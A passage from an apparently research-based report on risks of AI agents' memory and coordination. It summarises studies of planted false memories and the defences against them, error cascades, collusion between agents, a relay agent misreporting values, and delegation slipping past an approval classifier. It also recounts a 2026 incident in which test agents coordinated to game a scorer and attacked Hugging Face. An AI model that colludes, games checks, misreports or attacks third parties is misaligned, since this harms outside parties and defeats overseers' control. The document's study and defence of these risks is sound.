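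One user's entries can also affect another without disclosing anything private. If a manager tells a team's assistant to report figures in thousands, it may save this as a team rule and apply it to a colleague's payroll file. An ownership check would not prevent this, because everyone on the team is allowed to read the rule, so the assistant needs to record which work the rule applies to. People also change teams. Lin and colleagues propose testing the same stored history when a collaborator keeps access to a project, when they lose it, and when they lose it and then regain it.

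### How often planted entries lead to actions

Pulipaka and colleagues studied attackers who exploit the same cycle. They measured whether assistants built on six models would store a false memory from a document, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Measuring each step separately shows where an attack fails, but the results are easy to misread.

The writing test paired 700 ordinary documents with false memories. 500 of the memories were meant to change how the assistant talks, for example by making it favour a brand, and 200 were meant to change how it uses tools. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of the conversational trials and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. For memories about tool use, the rates fell to 91.5% and 81%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of the conversational memories but only 6.5% of those about tool use.

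These rates depend on the surrounding software as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini than in one modelled on ChatGPT. When a separate manager wrote the memories, overall rates ranged from 24.3% to 63.8% depending on the manager. The manager received only the user's request and the assistant's reply, so a false memory had to influence the reply before the manager could store it.

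To test the later stages, the researchers placed false memories among harmless ones and started a new session without the original document. When a task was related to a false memory about tool use, the manager retrieved that memory 94% to 98% of the time. Once the memory was in the context, the models took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations. In unrelated tasks, the manager retrieved the false memory 13% to 18% of the time, and the models used it after retrieval 6% to 17% of the time.

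The 60–89% figure is therefore a conditional rate. It describes what happens after an assistant has stored and retrieved the false memory, and says nothing about how often it gets that far. The probability of the whole attack is:

P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

The three rates can be multiplied only if they describe the same model, type of memory and type of later task. GPT-5.5's 99.8% is for conversational memories and its 79% rate of use is for tool use, so those two can't be combined. For memories about tool use and a related later task, GPT-5.5's result is 0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79, or about 69%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4%, because it rarely stored a false memory, though it used the memory in 60% of the evaluations where it had one.

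Even this calculation assumes that the memories a model stores are just as easy to retrieve and use as those in the later tests. GPT-5.4's three rates multiply to 79%, but when Pulipaka and colleagues combined the stages, the success rate for related tool-use tasks ranged from 3% to 66% across the models. The stages may not be independent, or the conditions may have differed. For conversational memories, the combined rates ranged from 41% to 73.9%.

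A forecast for real users would also need to include how often they open a malicious document and how often their later tasks relate to it. But a stored entry can affect more than one task. GPT-5.5 retrieved and used a false memory about tool use in roughly 1.7% of unrelated tasks (0.13 × 0.13). If the tasks were independent, the chance that it would do so at least once in 50 of them would be about 57%.

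The researchers also tried 25 attacks on public web interfaces, and 24 produced the intended memory in both ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This confirms that the problem exists outside a simulated setup. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the result does not estimate how often attacks work.

### How memory designs differ

MemoryDojo compares memory systems by giving them the same planted instruction. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each task in its own session. They planted the instruction once, in the result of a tool call, and tracked whether the assistant stored it, retrieved it and followed it in later sessions. The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna. In the main test, each sequence stayed within one kind of work. "Refined" means the researchers had reworded the instruction to work better against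 that memory system. The two columns on the right come from a harder test, which mixed several kinds of work and began with the 48 past conversations.

| System and what it stores | Later tasks that retrieved the instruction | Sequences affected | Sequences affected, refined wording | Sequences affected, long history | Correct recall, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM: linked notes | 90% | 46% | 71% | 31% | 77% |
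| Graphiti: a graph of relations | 33% | 25% | 30% | 13% | 70% |
| Letta: several tiers of memory | 65% | 17% | 51% | 0% | 65% |
| Mem0: extracted facts | 57% | 15% | 40% | 22% | 64% |
| Memora: facts linked to past episodes | 86% | 39% | 67% | 45% | 75% |

All the systems except Mem0 stored some form of the instruction in nearly every sequence, so most of the variation arose after storage. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the exact text, but its search returned facts about relations and not the instruction. Mem0 stored the instruction in only 61% of sequences, perhaps because its fact-extraction model sometimes omitted it.

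Assistants don't always follow an instruction they retrieve from memory. With the original wording, they followed it in about a quarter of the tasks where they retrieved it, or less often with Mem0. Refining the wording for Letta raised this share from 24% to 64%, while retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%. A memory system that looks safe against a crude attack may therefore do much worse against a careful one.

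The long histories reduced the attack's success, probably because the instruction had to compete with more entries. A-MEM and Memora, which recalled past conversations best, also retrieved the planted instruction most often, and this might be because a search that finds more of what the user said also finds more text from other people. This trade-off may not be fixed, since Graphiti recalled 70% correctly while retrieving the instruction in only 5% of later tasks. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, especially since they also differ in how much text they add to the context.

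Yang and colleagues found that an assistant can copy a planted instruction into new memory entries. The assistant retrieves the instruction, follows it, and then saves a record of the session as a new entry. When the instruction's wording was refined, 63% of A-MEM's retrievals of it included at least one of these later copies.

Stored records of past success create another vulnerability, because an agent may imitate them without checking them. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested a data analysis agent whose memory held 100 harmless records and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. The unsafe records made up 9% of the memory but 47.9% of the records retrieved (23 of 48). The test used only 12 requests, and it measured how often the agent retrieved the unsafe records, not how often it took the shortcuts.

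### What the remedies stop and what they cost

Software can check a memory entry when the assistant writes it or when it retrieves it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared such checks on 1,227 cases and ten models. Some cases used a single openly harmful entry, some spread the harm across several entries that each looked plausible, and some used an entry that mattered only in a certain situation, such as preparing a monthly report. The table shows how often the planted entries changed the response as the attacker intended.

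| Check | Correct answers with no attack | All attacks | Single entry | Several entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing | 93.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 94.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combination, including a filter for unusual entries | 93.8% | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

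The check made when the assistant writes an entry works best against a single harmful entry, because all the evidence is available then. It works less well when the harm depends on other entries or on a later request. The retrieval check works better against attacks spread over several entries, since these usually succeed only if the assistant retrieves all the entries together. Using both checks lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, although that figure doesn't include any extra time or computing.

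A standard filter that rejects statistically unusual text lowered accuracy more, reducing correct answers to 61.3%, and still let 58.6% of attacks succeed. MemPoison's test cases are also fixed, whereas a real attacker can adapt. Pulipaka and colleagues found that improved instructions reduced the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored false conversational memories to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it back up to 64.6%. Checking memories when they are written also cannot catch facts that are true at the time but later become false.

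Recorded provenance means storing where each entry came from. Gao and colleagues found that planted memories succeeded more often when they arrived through tools or other agents than through the user, so an entry's source helps show whether it was planted. The source also has to stay on record when entries are condensed, or a summary of a stranger's email will look like the assistant's own note.

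PerMIT combines provenance with an approval gate. The main model can't read stored content from outside sources until the user, or a model acting as a verifier, approves it. For sensitive actions, such as sending mail, the approval covers one exact value and one tool. In tests with automated verifiers, Jiang and colleagues found that no attacks succeeded. The gate gives someone more decisions to make and carries the same risk of approval fatigue as other gates. An approval also remains valid for later uses of that value with that tool. If the user approves Bob's address for a lunch invitation, the assistant can later send meeting notes there without asking again.

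An entry can be wrong even when its source is known, as when a user's stated preference is out of date. Lin and colleagues also describe research in which stronger penalties for untrusted sources improved accuracy but could exclude legitimate evidence. Srivastava and He propose that an agent cryptographically sign its own successful experiences and ignore unsigned ones. They haven't tested this, and the agent would presumably also sign the record of a task it judged successful but completed with an unsafe shortcut.

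Expiry dates would have solved the problem with the nursery note, and they limit how long a planted entry can do harm. But they can also delete information that is still true, so a penicillin allergy shouldn't expire the way a preference about meetings does. Keeping the entries the assistant uses most isn't a good substitute because, as Lin and colleagues note, this can preserve hostile entries and discard legitimate ones. If the expiry date resets each time an entry is copied or rewritten, the entry may never expire, so the date should be counted from the original source.

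Letting users read and edit memory entries is a good defence against errors about themselves, because they need no technical knowledge to see that "Dislikes meetings before ten" is out of date. It is less useful when the memory holds hundreds of records about how to process invoices, or a dormant instruction that looks like a normal office rule. The benchmarks don't measure whether people read their assistants' memories or notice false entries, so nobody should assume that people do.

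Separate stores prevent one user's private entries from reaching another, but users also lose what they could have learned from each other. Jiang and colleagues propose a compromise in which an entry becomes available without further checks only after enough different users or agents have confirmed it. None of the direct injections they tested reached that status. Separate stores can also help a single user. With one store for health and another for travel, the assistant would not have mentioned heart surgery in the flight booking, but it also would not have known to request a wheelchair.

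Deletion is hardest when one entry has contributed to many others. Lin and colleagues describe a study of stored skills in which removing the harmful skills recovered little of an agent's lost performance. Also removing everything derived from those skills recovered more, but not all.

Removing everything derived from a source can also erase much of an assistant's memory and make its later answers worse. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that makes derived memories unreadable when a user deletes their source. Short notes with few sources were much easier to correct than summaries of whole conversations. When LinEra summarised whole conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the memories, and its score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it took notes on four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell only from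 31.8 to 30.7.

A deployer can instead restore the whole memory to an earlier date, but this also deletes legitimate entries made since then. Restoring memory doesn't reverse actions the assistant has already taken, such as sending invoices to the wrong address.

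## Coordination: what changes when agents work together

Agents that coordinate can divide work that would take one of them much longer. They can also pass errors to each other during a job, much as memory can carry an error from one session to the next, and the agent that receives an error may have tools that the first one lacks. A deployer who allows coordination has to decide how to connect the agents, because the connections determine which agents can mislead the others and whether anyone would notice.

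### Four levels of coordination

| Level | Who gives instructions | What the agents share | Who can see the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The user | Nothing, since there is only one context | The agent, and the user through its log |
| Orchestrator with subagents | The user instructs the orchestrator, which instructs the subagents | Task descriptions and results | The orchestrator, but mostly through what the subagents report |
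| Peers inside one organisation | Several people or departments, and sometimes other agents | Messages, records and possibly a memory store | Nobody, unless the organisation combines the logs |
| Agents for different people or firms | Each agent's own user or company | Whatever each side sends | Nobody |

Suppose the user of the mail assistant is organising a conference. A single agent would compare venues, read the replies to invitations and track the budget in one context window. An orchestrator could instead have a subagent compare the venues, which requires the dates and the number of guests but not the mailbox. Coordination can therefore reduce how much each agent may read, but the orchestrator has to rely on the subagent's summary.

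If the finance and events departments each have their own assistant, the three agents work for one employer but have different permissions and take instructions from different people. They may share one spending limit, even though none can see what the others have spent.

When the assistant negotiates with a hotel's agent, the two sides want different prices, so anything the assistant discloses can cost its user money. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a supplier's agent and a purchaser's agent. In one setting, the product cost the supplier 70 and the purchaser would pay at most 150. The supplier's share of that difference was highest when its agent knew the purchaser's maximum, at 68%, or a price of about 124. Partial information had irregular effects, and in one condition the agents almost never reached a deal. Three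 runs per condition are too few to establish how much each extra fact is worth.

### Tasks on which more agents help or hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately and software combines their results. In centralised teams, an orchestrator coordinates the agents. In decentralised teams, agents exchange messages directly, and hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with direct messages. The researchers tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so a team couldn't score higher just by using more computing.

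The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent. On web browsing, decentralised teams did 9.2% better. On a planning task set in a game, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. These percentages are relative to the single agent's score, so an 80.8% improvement would raise a success rate from 30% to about 54%.

Agents can often research parts of a financial question separately, such as a company's revenue and its costs, but in the planning task each step depends on the ones before it. A single agent has the full history in its context, while a team has to compress it into messages and loses detail. Dividing a fixed budget also leaves each agent with less capacity for its own part, which was a particular problem on tasks with many tools.

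Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task set. As models improve, more tasks will pass that threshold, and deployers may have less reason to use a team for them. The exact figure should be treated with caution, though, because the statistical model behind these patterns explains only 37% of the variation in performance. The model did predict the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, so it is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting a score. Because the budgets were equal, the study also doesn't show how well a team would do if its user were willing to pay for more computing.

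Errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams but 4.4-fold in centralised ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the orchestrator checking results before combining them. However, the orchestrator's own mistakes can reach every other agent.

### How one error becomes a consensus

Suppose the venue agent reads an outdated web page and reports that a hall holds 80 people, when it now holds 50. The catering agent then orders 80 meals, and the invitations agent invites 80 guests. The user sees three documents that agree, but all three depend on the same web page.

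Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this process with an equation:

s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = (1 − δ) s<sub>i</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t)) × [1 − ∏<sub>j</sub> (1 − β s<sub>j</sub>(t))]

Here s<sub>i</sub>(t) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the error by round *t*, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. The product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads, and β is the chance that one such agent passes on the error in a round. For five agents that all read one another, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. An agent that reads the error from one other agent has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. If all four others repeat it, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%, even though repeating one source four times adds no evidence.

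Xie and colleagues also use the equation to derive a warning sign, which they call a heuristic. An error should grow at first if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ (the network's spectral radius) measures how strongly the agents' messages feed back into one another. For five agents, ρ is 4 if they all read one another and 2 if four workers communicate only through a hub. In a one-way chain nothing feeds back, so ρ is 0 and the rule predicts no growth. Yet in their own test of a chain, a marker planted in the first agent still reached 92% of the agents. The rule can therefore identify some dangerous networks, but a deployer shouldn't use it to declare a network safe.

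The main experiment used six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end of every run. In the sixth, an average of 89.2% of agents had. The teams included reviewers, but a reviewer who reads only the team's documents can check them for consistency without being able to verify the original notice.

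These figures probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because models give standing instructions more weight than a passing remark. When the researchers instead inserted a false claim into a message without any framing, it rarely corrupted the team's final product, except in one setting, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When they presented the claim as a requirement, such as company policy, it succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five of the frameworks.

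How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks with a central manager, an error planted in the manager reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker had an infection rate of only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. They found an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds before a correction at step 2 and 3.9 before one at step 6. But contaminated work accumulates the longer a team continues, so these averages measure how much there is to repair, not whether the repair succeeds.

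The researchers built a defence that divides each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them. In its fastest mode, the defence kept the error out of the final product in 89% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. It used about 1.7 times as many tokens for each safely completed job. Its strictest mode raised the rate to 94% but used about 4.5 times as many. Detecting errors without removing them barely helped, as only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

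### Collusion

Collusion happens when some agents in a group coordinate to pursue an outcome that conflicts with the group's goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the risks of interaction, alongside conflict and miscoordination, drawing on the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and colleagues. The paper tests whether two agents would start to collude if they had a private channel.

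The agents had to cooperate on tasks such as scheduling meetings, allocating software jobs or transferring hospital patients. Software could score every possible choice, so the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how far its result fell short of the best it could have achieved given what the others did. They then subtracted the pair's average regret from the other agents' average. If the pair each fell short by 1 point and the others by 3, the pair had an advantage of 2. A separate language model scored the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

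When a pair of agents had a private channel, their advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, although nobody had told them to favour themselves. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have some tendency to collude, but this count is weak support for that claim. If the channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about 32% of the time. The conversation score rose by at least one point in only two models. One of the private messages proposed that the pair avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary good teamwork.

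The private channel also let the pair communicate more, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of secrecy. Giving other pairs an extra public channel of the same size would help tell the two apart.

The evidence was much stronger when the researchers instructed the pair to maximise their joint reward. Their advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Agents can therefore collude when someone gives them a reason to, such as a malicious instruction. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than groups of ordinary departments. Some agents' messages contained plans to collude, but the agents then chose harmless actions. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore raise false alarms, while one that reads only actions would miss failed attempts.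 Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private messages and checking the agents' claims each reduced collusion.

Sellers' agents may also keep prices high without any private channel. Huang and colleagues had three agents sell identical goods that cost 10 each, with the lowest price winning every round. The agents could send one another public messages but were not told to cooperate. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices climbed over ten rounds or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. The results show that agents can end up with high prices without anyone asking them to, but five runs per condition are too few to show that the persona caused the difference.

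### A relay that misreports

An agent that passes information between other agents can gain by changing that information. Huang and colleagues tested this with a coordinator and two scouts exploring a map. The coordinator sent one scout a list of squares and their values, which ranged from −1 for a hazard to 2 for the best squares. That scout had to forward the list to the second scout, which had no map and no contact with the coordinator. Both scouts had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

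The relaying scout misreported 72 of 128 values, or 56%, and gave some false values in all eight runs. In one round, it reported a square worth 2 as worth 0 and a square worth 1 as worth 2. The other scout chose the square worth 1, leaving the square worth 2 for the relaying scout. The team still scored 3, the most it could have earned that round, so a supervisor watching only the team's score would have seen nothing wrong.

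The researchers created the conflict of interest, and they counted every incorrect value, including any that didn't benefit the relay. The 56% figure therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary subagent distorts what it passes on. But the design flaw is realistic, and a deployer can fix it by letting the recipient check the original source.

### Rules lost at handoffs

Agents can also break a rule together even when none of them has a conflicting goal or a false belief. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated workflows to study how limits, permissions and approvals get lost between agents in one company. They tested ten models in 1,158 runs.

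In one workflow, agents for support, billing and other services could each give a customer credit up to their own limit. The company also capped the total. Suppose the cap is $40 and three agents each give $15. Each credit may be within the agent's own limit, but the total is $5 over the cap. The agents broke the shared cap in 78% of runs, although they had a tool for checking earlier credits. Under stronger pressure to perform, they gave larger credits and checked the history less often.

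In another workflow, a series of small changes leads an agent to report an approval that nobody gave. In a meeting, a finance manager says that he is inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee hasn't approved it. One agent leaves the missing committee approval out of a summary, another marks the request as reviewed in the customer database, and a third tells the customer that the company has approved the discount. The last agent may be accurately reporting what the database contains.

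| Workflow | Failure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer credits | Combined payments exceed the cap | 47 of 60 runs | 0 of 20 |
| Incident review | Report repeats a powerful executive's false claim that a supplier was to blame | 24 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| Discount request | Email to the customer misstates the discount's status | 38 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
| Restricted records | Information reaches someone without permission to see it | 70 of 90 | 0 of 20 |
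| Contract review | The contract doesn't go to the reviewer with the relevant policy | 149 of 240 | 0 of 20 |

Ma and colleagues built the workflows to make these failures possible, so the failure rates before repair aren't estimates for real companies. The repairs are more encouraging. They changed the workflow but not the models, for example by adding an independent check of the evidence before anyone records the cause of an incident. But the researchers retested each repair with only one model, and zero failures in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as about 15%. An automated audit of the repaired workflows also raised 30 findings beyond the failures the repairs targeted.

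### What tests of single agents miss

Testing one billing agent can show that it never exceeds its own limit, but not that five agents will stay within a shared cap, because that depends on the sum of their payments. Likewise, a contract reviewer may perform perfectly in a test and then never receive the contract that needs its expertise. The relaying scout couldn't mislead other agents when it worked alone. In a team, the same error can spread to a tenth of the agents or to all of them, depending on which agent makes it.

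Ma and colleagues found that no model was safest across all five workflows, so choosing the safest model from separate tests doesn't solve this either. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, never falsely blamed the supplier but disclosed restricted information in two thirds of its runs. To find such failures, a deployer has to run the whole workflow and check the shared rule directly, such as by adding up the payments. Recording problems that later steps catch also helps. In the discount workflow, later agents corrected 60 of 96 errors before they reached the customer, and testing only the final email would have missed those 60.

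### Whose request is it?

Delegation makes it harder to tell what a person actually authorised. In the workflow with restricted records, an employee asked one agent for information, and that agent passed the question to a specialist agent with wider access. The specialist's answer often included information the employee wasn't permitted to see. The specialist could have checked the employee's permissions but didn't do so in any of the 90 runs. When it disclosed something it shouldn't have, the first agent passed it on to the employee in 70 of 73 cases. The repair was to attach the employee's permissions to the delegated request.

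Instructions can gain authority in a similar way. Suppose a user asks Claude Code why a program is slow. The orchestrator decides that an old database is responsible and tells a subagent to delete it. The subagent receives this instruction as a user message, so the deletion looks like the user's request. The approval classifier compares an agent's actions with the user's messages, so it could approve the deletion even though the user never asked for it.

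Anthropic deals with this by running the classifier before the orchestrator hands over the task, when the classifier can still compare the task with what the user asked for and block the delegation. The subagent's actions then go through the same checks as the orchestrator's. The check at delegation is especially important because a task that passes it by mistake will look authorised from then on.

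When the subagent finishes, the classifier runs again and reviews everything the subagent did, because a task that started out harmless can go wrong if the subagent reads a web page with a prompt injection. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but still gives them to the orchestrator. This preserves useful work when the classifier raises a false alarm, but safety then depends on how the orchestrator's model responds to the warning. Xie and colleagues found that detection did little without blocking, so a warning may not be enough, although they tested a different system. Anthropic's published results don't measure the handoff checks separately from the rest of auto mode.

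### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit known software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated, but some found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

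Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. They tried to find a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents also divided work among themselves. While it was active, one agent issued about 10% of all the assignments on the message board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that produced information for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone.

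The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact the report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the enormous records, so the figures for agents and messages are more certain than the explanation of why the agents under investigation acted as they did. OpenAI published its own report in August, but the investigators didn't see it before publication or check its claims.

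The incident shows that a deployer can't prevent coordination just by launching agents separately. OpenAI intended these agents to work alone, but they shared enough infrastructure to become peers, and one of them took on much of the role of an orchestrator. No person had authorised its instructions, yet other agents followed them and passed tasks on. Many also joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

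The test doesn't show how often agents will organise themselves in this way. The roughly 1,200 participants were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, but many of the others may never have found the message board. The test also combined unusual conditions, including impossible tasks, strong hacking skills and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Few of these conditions would apply to a subagent comparing conference venues.

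Many agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they discovered one another, so coordination didn't create the original motive either. It let them share methods and divide the work, and an attempt to cheat on a test became an attack on another company. There was no comparison group of similar agents without a message board, so the incident can't show how far the same agents would have gone alone.

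## How the settings change one another's risk

The risk that a new permission adds depends on what the assistant can already do. Letting an assistant read mail from strangers adds almost no risk of data theft if it has no private data and cannot send anything out. If it already holds private data and can send it out, reading that mail gives an attacker the last thing needed to steal the data.

### Harm as a conjunction of conditions

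Meta's Rule of Two works because data theft needs three conditions at once: untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them eliminates the risk of theft, whereas it would reduce the risk by only a third if each condition added an equal share.

Adding a new tool can also undo an earlier safeguard. Suppose a deployer removes the mail assistant's send function, then a month later adds a web browser so that the assistant can look up train times. The assistant can now send out stolen text by putting it in a web address, so it meets all three conditions again. Whoever approved the browser may not have known that the mailbox was safe only because the assistant had no way to send data out.

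Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states the idea formally. A system starts with a set of capabilities, *A*, and each rule turns several capabilities, held together, into a new one. The closure of *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If *F* is the set of forbidden outcomes, *A* is safe when cl(*A*) and *F* have nothing in common. The inbox theft needs only one rule:

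{reads strangers' text, reads private mail, sends data out} → theft

By this definition, an assistant with only the first two capabilities is safe, and so is one that can only send data out, but an assistant with all three is not. Spera proves more generally that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. Every subset of a safe set is also safe, so within the model, removing a capability never opens a new path.

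Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that the mathematics isn't new. Applying the model to an assistant's settings also takes some care. An approval gate is a restriction, so a deployer has to list "acts without approval" as the capability and treat adding the gate as removing that capability. Removing memory may also remove a protective note, such as a record that a client asked for no more emails. And because each capability is either present or absent, the model can show that a path exists but not how often a system follows it.

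Spera also examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one capability at once. Such steps are therefore common in ordinary tool use, though this doesn't show how many harms depend on combining capabilities.

### Safin and Balta's design space

Safin and Balta place two of the settings on one diagram. One axis is autonomy, with the five user roles from operator to observer. The other is their ladder of access and action, from supplied text to committed writes. They illustrate the diagram with four configurations.

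| Configuration | Autonomy | Access and action | Example | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Baseline | Low | Low | A person pastes in a document and copies the summary into another system | Almost no value as an agent |
| B. Supertool | Low | High | An official triggers each step, and the agent updates a record or sends a formal notice | Workable even under strict rules |
| C. Autonomous monitor | High | Read-only | An agent scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard | Workable even under strict rules |
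| D. Transformative agent | High | High | An agent completes a procurement process and writes to official records at every step | The most valuable and the hardest to deploy |

A mail assistant that sends a reply only when its user tells it to is close to B. One that reads mail overnight and leaves a briefing is close to C, and one that answers every message while its user sleeps is close to D.

Safin and Balta argue that higher autonomy narrows the range of workable action rights. A person who directs each step can correct a mistake before it matters, so the agent can have powerful tools. With less human involvement, the model has to get more right on its own, and the deployer has to limit the model's tools to those it can handle reliably. The EU's AI Act adds to this pressure by requiring human oversight of high-risk applications.

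The diagram shows the trade-off as illustrative curves that connect equally workable configurations. Safin and Balta say they assume no formal relationship between the axes, and that turning the curves into thresholds would require empirical work. A deployer therefore can't use the diagram to decide whether a particular mail assistant should be allowed to send replies overnight.

The argument also depends on people correcting mistakes when they have the chance. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a user who did the same would make configuration B much less safe than it appears in the diagram.

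The curves can also move. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so a deployer may be able to run a task unattended that needed approval with a weaker one. Safin and Balta's own document-routing system changed in a similar way. In one version, an expert had to confirm each item before the system emailed it to the responsible office. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped this checkpoint and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. The system now emails most items at the highest level of autonomy.

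Dropping the checkpoint was a reasonable response to fewer ordinary errors, but accuracy on ordinary documents doesn't show how the system would handle a hostile one. An attacker can write a document that the classifier will send to the wrong office with high confidence. A deployer who drops a checkpoint because of a low error rate should also test the system against deliberate attacks.

### Memory can reduce how often an agent asks

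Safin and Balta's diagram has no axis for memory. They treat it as part of an agent's internal architecture, which they consider largely independent of autonomy and access. Recent experiments suggest that memory can change an agent's autonomy in practice.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent could save a note about that instruction. The researchers then started new sessions with 300 simulated high-stakes tasks from coding and everyday life. In each task, the agent could discover a reason to ask the user or run a safety check before acting.

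Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With notes from the chores, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The experiment involved no attacker, and the user had never asked the agent to skip checks on anything important.

Part of the problem was how the agents wrote their notes. They often turned a request made during one clean-up into a standing rule, and 93% of 599 rated notes were broader than the user's instruction. But more accurate notes wouldn't be enough, because agents given the raw transcript of the earlier session instead still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of episodes. The software also loaded the memory automatically every time, so a system that retrieves only relevant notes might do better.

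These results matter most for agents that decide when to stop and ask. A note in memory can make such an agent behave as if its user had granted it more autonomy, but the note can't remove an approval gate in the harness. A deployer who adds memory therefore has more reason to use fixed gates for important actions.

### Memory and rules that apply to one session

Meta's Rule of Two applies within one session, so text that the assistant saves for a later session can get around it.

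Suppose the mail assistant has two kinds of session. In the morning, it reads private mail and messages from strangers but can't send anything. In the afternoon, it can use private files and send messages, but it reads only text from trusted people. Each session has only two of the three properties, which is permitted. But if the assistant saves a line from a stranger's message as a preference in the morning and loads it in the afternoon, the afternoon session has all three, because it now also reads untrusted text.

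*MemHarmBench* (2026) shows how hard it can be to notice an attack stored in memory. An imported note contains an instruction to use a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent stores this as a default rule. In a later session, the user asks for a routine summary, and the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The user's request is harmless, so checking it would not reveal the attack.

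*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes the same pattern. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the later session "inherits an authority decision that no human makes."

A deployer can fix the rule by counting memory as a session input. If a saved entry came partly from untrusted text, any session that loads it is processing untrustworthy input. Memory can also carry private data from one session to another. An assistant might summarise its user's mail on Monday and load that summary on Tuesday while researching hotels on the open web. The Tuesday session then has untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, although the assistant never opened the mailbox that day.

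Applying this version of the rule to whole sessions would make memory much less useful. *AgentKernel* (2026) gives the example of a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. If the software labels everything by the strictest standard, even the preference becomes untrusted and secret, and later sessions can hardly use it. Labelling each item separately keeps the preference available, as long as summaries keep the labels.

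### How agents combine their permissions

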